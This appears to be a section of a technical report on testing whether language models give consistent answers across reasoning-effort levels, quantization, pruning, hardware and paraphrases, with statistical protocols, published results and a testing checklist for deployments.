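Little published work compares recent models' individual answers across effort levels, and there seems to be no published figure for answer agreement that counts matching wrong answers. The closest study, by Sun and colleagues, uses the same tasks throughout and counts those gained and lost between effort levels for eight models from 2026.

A model can fail at higher effort on problems it solved at lower effort. Inkling, an open-weight model, solved a net 16 more GPQA science questions at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed 5 that it had solved at low effort. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol failed 8 that it had solved at high effort when it went to the next level up, and solved 5 that it had failed.

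But they ran the command-line tasks only once per level. If effort made no difference, there would still be a 29% chance that at least 8 of the 13 flips were losses. The GPQA result uses four attempts per level, but a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is an unstable measure. If a model has a 25% chance of success per attempt at both levels, it will solve the question at least once in four attempts 68% of the time, so there is a 22% chance that the question will count as lost even though effort had no effect.

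The paper's summary says that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", but a footnote that deserves more attention adds that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

Their appendix contains the data for a better comparison, from four runs at each effort level on 113 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. To find out whether it is worthwhile to start at low effort and retry at high effort after a failure, they calculated how often at least one of two attempts succeeds for each combination of levels.

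Together, these figures also measure how much the effort level changes the results beyond background noise. If a model solves a task with probability p at low effort and q at high effort, subtracting the other two figures from twice the mixed one gives (p − q)². The average of this over tasks is the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate between levels minus the average flip rate within them.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Excess flip rate |
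|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% | 0.8% |

"High" here means the level called xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where the two levels are high and max. Effort clearly changes which tasks the first four models solve. For GLM-5.2, switching levels flips hardly more results than repeating a level does, so many of the 26 changes in its any-of-four count (18 tasks gained and 8 lost) may be noise. Modest real effects are still possible, since the 0.8% excess in flipped results corresponds to a typical difference of about 9 percentage points in a task's chance of success.

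In all five models, going from low to high effort loses fewer tasks than going from one high-effort run to another. The table's last two attempt columns both include a high-effort attempt and differ only in how often the other attempt succeeds when that one fails. A low-effort run solves fewer of those failed tasks than a second high-effort run would, by 3 to 14 points. Losses are smaller from low effort partly because it has fewer successes to lose, especially in GPT-5.6-luna.

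### A protocol for effort levels

The general procedure for comparing settings still applies, but effort levels need some additional steps.

1. **Log what the model did.** For every response, record the reasoning tokens, the response time and whether the model reached a final answer, and count missing and late answers separately. Set the effort explicitly, because leaving it out may not select the level one expects. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 cost about one cent more per call with effort set to high than with the setting omitted.

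2. **Mix the levels in time.** Send each question at all levels close together and in random order. Zhang, Zhang and Liu found that the accuracy gap between two levels of one model varied from 7 to 26 points across four dates. If a tester runs one level this week and another next week, a change in the service could look like an effect of effort.

3. **Repeat every level.** Two runs per level are enough for overall rates, but identifying the particular questions that effort makes worse takes many more. Telling a 90% chance of success from a 70% one on a single question requires about 60 runs at each level.

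4. **Compare losses with losses.** Count the right answers that disappear between low and high effort, and those that disappear between two low-effort runs. If extra effort never reduces the chance of success on any question, the first number should not exceed the second, apart from sampling error. This is because the expected loss on a question is p(1 − q) between levels and p(1 − p) between low-effort runs, and the first can't be larger when q is at least p.

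In the example at the start of this section, the model answered 70 questions correctly at low effort, then at high effort missed 4 of those and gained 14 others. Suppose a second low-effort run misses 6 of the 70 and gains 6 others. The 4 losses are then no evidence that extra reasoning harms the model, because repeating the low-effort run lost more. The 14 gains are more than twice the 6 from the second low-effort run. If that run had missed only 1 of the 70, and the same proportions held over several thousand questions, the tester could conclude that extra reasoning makes the model worse on some questions, even though it improves the average.

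## What agreement shows about consistency for users

Hannah and colleagues say that higher agreement between expert counts yields "stable user-facing behavior", but their evidence comes from benchmark questions. Agreement on those questions describes what users see only if the questions resemble real requests. Someone must also ask the same question again or compare answers with another person, the setting must change between the two requests, and the difference between the replies must matter to the people reading them.

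### How often users encounter two settings

Suppose a service handles 80% of requests at a high setting and 20% at a low one, chosen independently for each request. Two requests then get different settings 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Suppose also that answers disagree on 10% of questions when the settings differ and on 4% when they are the same. The visible disagreement, meaning the chance that two people who ask the same question get different answers, is

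0.32 × 10% + 0.68 × 4% = 5.9%.

Users would see 4% even if the operator never changed the compute setting, so varying it adds only 1.9 percentage points. The table shows how the result depends on the operator's policy.

| How the service assigns settings | Chance of different settings | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every request at the high setting | 0% | 4.0% |
| 5% of requests at the low setting | 9.5% | 4.6% |
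| 20% at the low setting | 32% | 5.9% |
| 50% at the low setting | 50% | 7.0% |
| First request always high, second always low | 100% | 10.0% |

The last row describes someone who asks a question on a quiet evening and again at the busiest hour, or two colleagues who pay for different service tiers. The first row better fits someone who repeats a question within a minute, because the load has had little time to change.

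Most requests are never repeated. If one request in 20 repeats an earlier one, then 1,000 requests include 50 repeats, and about three of those get a different answer. Two of the three would differ even if the setting never changed. The effect is larger for a company that runs the same list of questions every week. If the list has 20 questions and the setting is chosen independently for each answer, all the answers match the previous week's about 30% of the time, compared with 44% if the setting never changes.

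A user who asks a question only once sees no inconsistency, but may still get a worse answer because the servers were busy. Agreement doesn't measure this loss of accuracy.

### Matching answers with different explanations

Users often read the reasons as well as the answer, and the reasons can change while the answer stays the same. In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026) tested this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of medical exam questions. They compressed the models by storing their weights, activations and cached calculations in 4 bits. Average accuracy went from 36.9% to 37.0%, but the compressed copies chose the same answer as the originals only 68.4% of the time.

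For questions on which the original model and its copy gave the same answer, GPT-5.4 split the original's explanation into separate clinical claims and judged whether the copy's explanation supported each one. For Llama-3 on the MedExpQA test, the copy's explanations supported only 53% of the claims (95% confidence interval 46% to 61%). In one example, both versions chose the same treatment for a cancer patient's nerve pain, but the copy added that the patient's morphine and laxative might be contributing to the pain.

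The 53% probably overstates what compression did. The main results include no comparison between two differently sampled explanations from the original model, which might also share only some of their claims. The automatic judge was stricter than the two people who checked a sample of its decisions. The figure also covers a minority of the questions, because this model and its copy agreed on only about a third of the answers. A missing claim is not necessarily a medical error, because a different explanation can be equally sound.

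They also tested whether an explanation supports the model's own answer. They removed direct mentions of the answer from the explanation, gave the explanation back to the same model and checked whether it chose the same option again. On MedExpQA, the share of cases in which it did fell from 90.4% to 56.5% after compression. These cases include questions on which the compressed copy had changed its answer. On the other two question sets the share fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so the size of the drop varies a lot with the questions.

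Kim and colleagues also developed a compression method that preserves the parts of an explanation that support the answer. It raised average agreement with the original from 68.4% to 79.9%, but accuracy fell from 37.0% to 35.4%. When the original is often wrong, a compressed version that agrees with it more also repeats more of its mistakes.

If a model gives the same answer but different reasons, a doctor who checks the reasons could accept the answer one day and reject it the next. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which changed explanations affected how accurate and consistent people thought a system was. If a service shows its reasoning, the tester should compare explanations for a sample of matching answers from different settings, and from two runs at one setting.

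### From multiple-choice tests to conversation

Dutta and colleagues tested whether compressed models that do well on multiple-choice questions also do well in conversation. They gave the models the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten.

| Model | Original's score | Scores of compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 6.38 | 6.02–6.38 |
| Llama2-13b | 6.52 | 6.44–6.86 |
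| Llama2-70b | 7.43 | 6.80–7.23 |
| Yi-6b | 6.19 | 5.75–6.10 |
| Yi-34b | 7.39 | 7.05–7.34 |

In one evaluation, most compression methods made the larger models worse at conversation. Performance fell more on the follow-up questions, with a drop of up to 10% for Llama2-70b. This is plausible because the answer to a follow-up depends on the model's first reply as well as on the question.

The MT-Bench scores are too noisy to support a much stronger conclusion. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama2-70b flipped only 0.26% of MMLU answers, yet it scored 0.21 points below the original on MT-Bench. A gap of that size probably means little, because one copy of Llama2-13b scored 0.35 points higher than its original, though it is also possible that conversation is far more sensitive to compression. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but the same noise could account for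 some of the losses. All six copies of Llama2-70b are also compared with a single score for the original, so if that score was high by chance, every copy would look worse.

Dutta and colleagues also read the replies of Llama2-70b and two of its copies, one 8-bit and one 4-bit. They found problems in the replies to about 30 prompts and describe ten of them. When the prompt asked for every sentence to start with an A, the 4-bit copy capitalized the second word of each sentence instead. Both copies treated pi as a variable when listing the variables in some equations. MMLU wouldn't reveal failures like these because it doesn't test whether a model follows instructions about form. But a selection of bad replies doesn't show how often the copies did worse, and on one of the ten prompts the 4-bit copy was right while the 8-bit copy was wrong. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their reading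 was subjective and may not be representative.

For the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more on MT-Bench, so the multiple-choice results carry some information about conversation. But they don't show what share of conversations will change, so an operator can't infer from 5% flips on MMLU that 5% of conversations will change.

### Disagreement concentrated in a few requests

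Suppose two settings disagree on 20 of 1,000 requests, so agreement is 98%. If all 20 are among the 50 requests that the model should refuse, the settings disagree on 40% of those requests and on none of the other 950. The 98% average is correct, but it would badly mislead anyone responsible for safety.

Compression can affect refusals this unevenly. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) gave three models the same harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the change in the share of safe responses, in percentage points, under two 4-bit methods.

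| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |

A tester who used only English would have found almost nothing wrong with the Qwen and Gemma copies. Some of the lost safe responses became irrelevant or nonsensical rather than harmful, and the researchers counted these separately. The figures are net changes, so they may understate how many individual responses changed.

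A large change in a model's responses can be an improvement. Al Hakim and colleagues made a lower-precision copy of Llama-3.1-8B but kept the 60% of weights that mattered most for fairness and safety at full precision. The share of safe responses in Arabic rose from 31.9% in the original to 89.1% in the copy. At least 57% of the Arabic responses must have changed, so the copy would fail any reasonable test of agreement with the original. A tester has to look at the direction of the changes before deciding whether they are a problem.

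Other studies of refusals also give mixed results. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that earlier work found compression could make a model either less or more likely to refuse. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, refusals deteriorated sharply as pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights, while 4-bit quantization preserved them better.

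Averages can hide changes in social bias too. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13 to 21% of responses flipped on three bias tests even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarizes results by Hua and colleagues, apparently from the same study, in which average bias scores moved by less than 2% but the differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%.

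Accuracy can be just as uninformative about bias. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that compressing one small model lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 43.3% to 42.9%, but lowered its rate of biased responses by 15.1 points. A lower rate isn't always an improvement, since a model can also give fewer biased responses by declining to answer more often.

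Compressing a model can increase errors more for some groups than for others. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) describes an image classifier whose error rate rose by 25% overall after compression, but by 8% for young men and 49% for older men. The original was about 95% accurate, so the 25% increase lowered overall accuracy by little more than one percentage point. However, *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) found that compression sometimes helped minority groups on datasets that a model easily overfits.

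Agreement is best reported separately for each group or type of request that matters, but a general test usually contains too few requests of each kind. If none of 50 refusals changes between settings, the true rate of change could still be nearly 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 refusals with no changes.

### How people react when a system changes

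Even an improvement can hurt users if it changes which answers are wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers decide whether objects were defective with the help of an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead choose a safe alternative that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares.

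Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, but if it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than workers whose system had stayed at 80%.

A worker who knows exactly when the original system is wrong accepts the other 80% of its recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, the updated system is wrong on 15% of objects and the worker accepts all of those wrong recommendations. Average earnings then drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object until the worker learns the new pattern of errors.

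Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old system's correct answers that stay correct after an update. This score equals joint correctness divided by reference accuracy, and it was 91% in the earlier invented test of 100 questions. When they retrained simple models on more data to predict deaths in hospital, loan defaults and reoffending, performance improved but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%.

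The experiment's design made users depend on learning the system's errors. Workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, and they found out after every round whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback, so they may never learn a chatbot's weaknesses well enough for a change to disrupt them. If they do learn those weaknesses, a compute setting that varies with load could be harder to cope with than a single update, because they would have to learn two patterns of error without knowing which one applied.

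In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models. They argue that changes from one wrong answer to another also matter, because users may have learned to cope with a model's usual mistakes. Their extended measure therefore counts losses plus these changes, which would be 7% + 6% = 13% in the invented test.

Training a small add-on for a new model can reduce losses when a service switches to it. Wherever the add-on predicts the next token correctly, it learns to match the new model, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. This cut losses by up to 40%, for example when replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2. The result concerns model outputs, so it is still an assumption that users would be more satisfied.

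People may not be able to tell when a system has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify historical photographs with a face-recognition search. The software silently picked one of two models for each search, and after every search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9% of the time.

Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't, so they were simply inclined to say that something had changed. The paper presents these results as success rates of 57% and 38%, and says participants were better at detecting a change than at recognizing that nothing had changed. The older model returned an average of 378 results and the newer one 20, but most searches used a new photograph, so participants could rarely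 compare two responses to the same request. Chatbot users are usually in the same position.

User complaints are a poor measure of consistency because users can miss a real change or complain about one that never happened. They may also keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, as people often did in a study cited in *Assessing Policy Updates*.

When people see several answers, they may treat agreement as evidence of truth. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss an effect. In interviews, one participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Skipping that check would be a mistake whenever the model repeats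 the same error. Participants who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle doubted the model's reasoning, while some who had asked for advice welcomed the variety. How much disagreement matters therefore depends on the request as well as on how much the answers differ.

### When Claude Code's default effort changed

A small change in average test results can matter to users, as a case from 2026 shows. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks.

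Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change inside the product and then made the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. The company restored the high default on April 7, after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

The change in effort can't explain all the complaints, because other changes overlapped with it. From March 26 to April 10, a fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful. An instruction to write more briefly, added on April 16 and removed four days later, lowered one test score by 3%. Fortune (2026) reports that "adaptive thinking", which varies the amount of reasoning from task to task, also arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. Anthropic says that early complaints were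 hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic's account doesn't say how many tasks succeeded at high effort and failed at medium, or the reverse. That count could have shown whether a slight average loss came from a few kinds of task that users cared about. It would not have caught the memory fault unless the test included sessions left idle for an hour. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the reported problems at first.

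### Agreement as an inexpensive warning

Despite these gaps, agreement is worth measuring because it takes few resources and can reveal changes that average scores miss. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as "only a warning" that a compressed model behaves differently, which may or may not lead to visibly worse results in other tasks. Flips are still useful if they help the operator decide where to look for problems.

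Measuring agreement doesn't require an answer key, so an operator can run 1,000 recent requests, with any earlier conversation they depend on, twice at each setting. Those 4,000 replies are enough to show whether answers differ much more often between settings than between two runs at the same setting.

The operator can then read the replies that differ. If one run at each setting gives 100 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, a person can check just those 100 and separate harmless differences from changed advice or changed refusals. Reading them can also show whether the disagreements are concentrated in one kind of request. In the example with 98% agreement, reading the 20 pairs that differ would show that all of them came from requests the model should have refused.

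Besides the disagreements, the operator should read perhaps 50 matching pairs in full, because matching answers can come with different reasons. Dangerous requests may be too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests, so they need their own test set.

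## Choosing between agreement and other consistency and robustness tests

Several common tests compare a model's answers under two conditions and report the share that match. Each test changes something different, so a good result on one is only weak evidence of how the model will do on the others.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across settings | Experts, depth, precision or reasoning effort | Trained model, prompt | Does the answer depend on how much the model computes? |
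| Churn between training runs | Random seed, order of the data | Design, training data, prompt | Would training the model again change the answer? |
| Churn between versions | Training data, weights or design | Prompt | Which answers will an update change? |
| Paraphrase stability | Wording | Model, setting, meaning of the prompt | Does the answer depend on how the user puts the question? |
| Self-agreement | Random sampling or numerical noise | Model, setting, prompt | Would asking again change the answer? |
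| Cross-vendor agreement | Processors and low-level code | Weights, prompt | Would moving to other hardware change the answer? |
| Robustness to shifted or adversarial input | The input, which becomes noisy, unfamiliar or hostile | Model, setting | Does the model still perform well on harder inputs? |

"Consistency" can refer to stable accuracy rather than stable answers. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) ran three language models repeatedly on 240 arithmetic problems and defined consistency by how little accuracy varied between runs. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, scored about 30% at every temperature, which counts as highly consistent under that definition. Since 30% is about 73 problems, two runs could have solved entirely different ones, and measuring self-agreement would show whether they did.

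### Churn between training runs and versions

Prediction churn is the share of examples on which two models give different predictions. It has the same formula as the disagreement rate between settings, and the same limits. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) that an update raising accuracy from 90% to 91% could change between 1% and 19% of predictions.

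Disagreement between retrained models has a different cause from disagreement between compute settings, because retraining produces new weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10 while fixing different sources of randomness. When nothing was fixed, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 8.0% of pictures. Giving them the same starting weights lowered this to 5.7%. Also fixing the order of the training data removed all disagreement on a CPU, but 3.7% remained on a GPU, where tiny numerical differences grew during training. Accuracy was about 91.7% throughout.

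High churn between training runs doesn't mean that a model will change its answers when an operator lowers the compute setting, and stable answers across settings don't mean that the next version will give the same ones. The two tests overlap when a company permanently replaces a model with a quantized copy, because the replacement is both a change of precision and an update.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tried to predict churn before an update. They trained sets of models with nearly equal accuracy and found that the examples these models disagreed on often included most of those whose predictions changed after a later update. Running one model at several settings would take less compute than training several models, but their result doesn't show that it would find the same unstable examples.

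### The same weights on different hardware

Cross-vendor tests run the same weights on processors from different vendors. In an October 2026 study of NVIDIA and AMD processors, Fuadi and colleagues traced one source of mismatch to the built-in matrix multiplication instructions, which add up the same products in different ways. When both processors added the products one at a time in the same order, all 15,552 results in the test matched exactly.

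Of 128 replies, 21 from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen1.5-MoE were identical on the two processors. Switching just the AMD processor to 32-bit arithmetic lowered Llama's count to 11, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at about 67%. With 32-bit arithmetic on both processors, the number of identical OLMoE replies rose from 44 to 126. Getting identical replies depends more on both processors rounding in the same way than on either one being precise.

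Hardware can also affect a model indirectly, through training. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small model to imitate OLMoE's output probabilities, once with OLMoE running on NVIDIA hardware and once on AMD. The two small models gave different answers to 431 MMLU questions (3.1%), although their accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. Changing the order of the training data, rather than the hardware, changed 2,445 answers. The small model scored barely above chance, so many of its answers were probably easy to change.

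### Rewording the question

Paraphrase tests keep the compute setting fixed and change the wording. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) defines stability as the share of paraphrases that receive the most common response, averaged over prompts. Stability differs from pairwise agreement. If six of ten paraphrases get the same response and the other four each get a different one, stability is 60%, but only 15 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 33%. Stability over ten paraphrases can't fall below 10%, even if every response is different.

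In a January 2026 experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was pruned in stages. Its stability rose from 23.8% to 55.9% with 32% of its parameters removed. Perplexity improved from 35.9 to 28.4, but no accuracy figures were reported.

It is unclear whether pruning caused the improvement. At each stage, the pruned model was also trained to imitate a larger one, and the unpruned model didn't get the same extra training. Stability rose to 51.8% after just 15% of the parameters were removed, so the training may explain most of the improvement.

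Their more detailed results also conflict with the headline. These cover 50 prompts of each kind, with ten paraphrases per prompt.

| Prompts | Stability before pruning | Stability with 32% removed |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 29.6% | 31.6% |
| Facts | 44.0% | 23.2% |

The average of the two rows falls from 36.8% to 27.4%. The headline figures must come from other prompts or another calculation, since 23.8% is below both figures for the original model and 55.9% is above both for the pruned one. Flouro and Chadwick work at the company developing the patent-pending method.

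A stability score needs an accuracy figure beside it because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. In one example, an original model and its pruned version were asked for the largest planet in ten different ways. The original gave varied answers, including Jupiter, while the pruned model said six times that the largest planet is the sun.

Pruning may change many of a model's answers even if it makes the model more stable across paraphrases. For example, if the original model's answer varies with the wording of a question and the pruned model always gives the same answer, the pruned model is more stable but disagrees with the original on some wordings.

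A tester who expects poor inputs has to include them in the comparison, because ordinary inputs may not show how much compression affects harder ones. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that removing half the weights from an image classifier lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. However, pruned classifiers were more sensitive than the originals to blur, noise and naturally misleading photographs, especially after heavy pruning.

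### Estimating error from disagreement

The strongest argument for treating agreement as evidence of accuracy comes from research on separately trained networks. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with different random seeds and compared their answers on new pictures. The disagreement rate was close to the test error, so they could estimate the error without an answer key. This match is surprising because two classifiers with the same error rate could disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate.

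The explanation depends on calibration across a large group of networks trained in the same way. The group is calibrated if, for every fraction q, among all picture-class pairs where a fraction q of the networks choose that class for that picture, the class is correct in a fraction q of the pairs.

Suppose that 70% of the networks call each of a set of pictures a cat and 30% call it a dog. If the group is calibrated, 70% of the pictures do show cats and the rest show dogs. The chance that two randomly chosen networks disagree is

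0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

The true labels are split in the same proportions as the networks' answers, so a network is as likely to disagree with the true label as with another network. Averaged over all the pictures, the rate of disagreement between networks therefore equals the error rate.

The disagreement rate doesn't equal the average error if the networks share too many mistakes. If 90% of the networks label each picture a cat but only 60% of the pictures show cats, two randomly chosen networks disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, while the average error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%.

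Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a group of networks, the average gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of the group's total calibration error. In one experiment, networks with different starting weights and training data had an error of 33.6% and a disagreement rate of 34.8%. When only the order of the data differed, the error was 33.5% and the disagreement rate was 30.2%.

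Checking the calibration on new data requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when errors are most likely.

We have even less reason to expect disagreement to equal error when the outputs come from one model at different compute settings, because the settings share weights and therefore many errors. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the error was always about 8.3%. Disagreement between training runs was 8.0% when nothing was fixed, but fell to 3.7% or zero when the runs shared their starting weights and data order.

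When a test compares outputs at different compute settings, the disagreement rate depends mainly on how large a change the tester chooses. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantized copies of Qwen3-0.6B and gave them 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy answered 50.5% of them incorrectly.

| Copy compared with the 8-bit one | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 6-bit | 15.8% |
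| 5-bit | 32.4% |
| 4-bit | 50.6% |
| 3-bit | 74.3% |

The 4-bit figure matches the error almost exactly, but only by coincidence. Someone without the answer key would have no reason to choose it over the others.

Models that share only a starting point are an intermediate case. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model and used their agreement to estimate accuracy on shifted data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates had an average relative error of 15% when the copies' final layers started from different random values. The error was about 36% when the copies differed only in the order or choice of their training data, because those copies agreed too often on the corrupted images.

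Even independently trained models can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) study models that predict a number by combining k simpler models. They prove that the expected squared difference between two such models, trained independently, is at most four times the amount by which doubling k would reduce the expected squared error. If doubling k would barely help, the two models must agree closely, however large their errors are.

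### Flagging individual answers for review

Disagreement might still help an operator decide which answers a person should check, even if it can't estimate the overall error. The earlier results for Yi-34b support this, since the original model was much more likely to be wrong when its 4-bit copy gave a different answer. But the model's confidence may flag the same answers without a second run.

Khan and T tested this by having an 8-bit copy of a model answer each question and giving a 6-bit copy the same prompt. Their error score was the total probability that the 6-bit copy gave to answers other than the one the 8-bit copy chose. They compared this score with entropy, which measures how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its probability over the options, and with the 8-bit copy's uncertainty about its answer after they shifted the order of the options.

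The table gives each score's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table also gives the extra memory traffic each score requires, relative to one 8-bit run.

| Error score | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt of the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
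| Doubt after shifting the options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement with the 6-bit copy was no better than the confidence score, which needs no second copy. Combining the two raised the smaller model's AUROC by only 0.009. This makes sense because compression mostly overturns near-ties, and the 8-bit copy's own probabilities already identify those. Heavier compression didn't help either. At 3 bits, one disagreement score became slightly misleading because the compressed copy disagreed most with confident answers.

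This result comes from two small models answering with a single letter under simulated quantization, and it may not hold for settings that change the computation in other ways, such as reasoning effort. However, *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports a related weakness for reasoning models. A model that keeps giving the same interim answer may not have finished reasoning.

A different model can be a better check because it doesn't share the first one's weights. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the first model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But when Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own probabilities.

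Hooker and colleagues suggested in 2019 using disagreement between pruned and unpruned classifiers to choose images for people to inspect. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an unpruned classifier was right on 39.8% of the images where the two kinds disagreed and 76.8% of all images. But they compared the most common answers from 30 trained networks of each kind, which takes far more compute than running one model at two settings. People also judged that 20% of the images with disagreement had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent errors may have been due to the labels.

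To find out whether disagreement is useful for a particular service, a tester needs a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. The tester uses half the sample to choose the settings and the score, and the other half to compare that score with the model's own confidence. The comparison should cover as many answers as staff can review. Suppose they can check 50 in every 1,000. If the 50 least confident answers include 20 errors and the 50 with the most disagreement include 21, the second run isn't worth paying for. The tester should also try using the same compute to rerun the questions with reordered options or a different model.

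### Two models that fail opposite tests

Suppose a shop accepts returns of used kettles, and customers ask its support assistant the same question in two ways: "Can I return an opened kettle?" and "I've used my kettle. Can I still send it back?" Here is how two invented models answer.

| | Full setting, "opened" | Full setting, "used" | Reduced setting, "opened" | Reduced setting, "used" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
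| Model A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model B | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Model A passes a test across compute settings but fails on paraphrases, because it has learned to associate the word "used" with a refusal and still does so with fewer experts. Model B passes a paraphrase test at either setting but fails across settings, because it retrieves the shop's exception for kettles only with the extra experts.

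Each model gives two right answers out of four. Model A's customers could get a different answer at any time of day by rewording the question, while model B's customers would have to ask again when the load had changed. A tester who runs both wordings at both settings will find both faults.

### Which tests to run before a deployment

The choice depends on what is going to change once the service is running. Accuracy belongs in every row of this table.

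| Decision | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Vary compute with load | Agreement between all the settings in use, with self-agreement at each; separate tests of requests the model should refuse |
| Replace a model with a compressed copy | Losses and gains against the original; shifted inputs like those the service receives |
| Release a retrained model | Churn against the current version, especially right answers lost |
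| Move to another vendor's processors | Whole replies from the same weights on both; expert choices too, for a mixture-of-experts model |
| Open an assistant to the public | Paraphrases, repeated sampling and adversarial prompts, at the lowest setting that users will get as well as the full one |
| Send doubtful answers to a person | Errors caught per review, compared with the model's own confidence |

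Some decisions change two things at once, such as moving to AMD processors and to 8-bit weights. To decide only whether to go ahead, the tester can compare the current service directly with the planned one. If the answers differ too much, the tester can run the other two combinations (the old precision on the new processors, and the new precision on the old ones) to help identify which change to reconsider.
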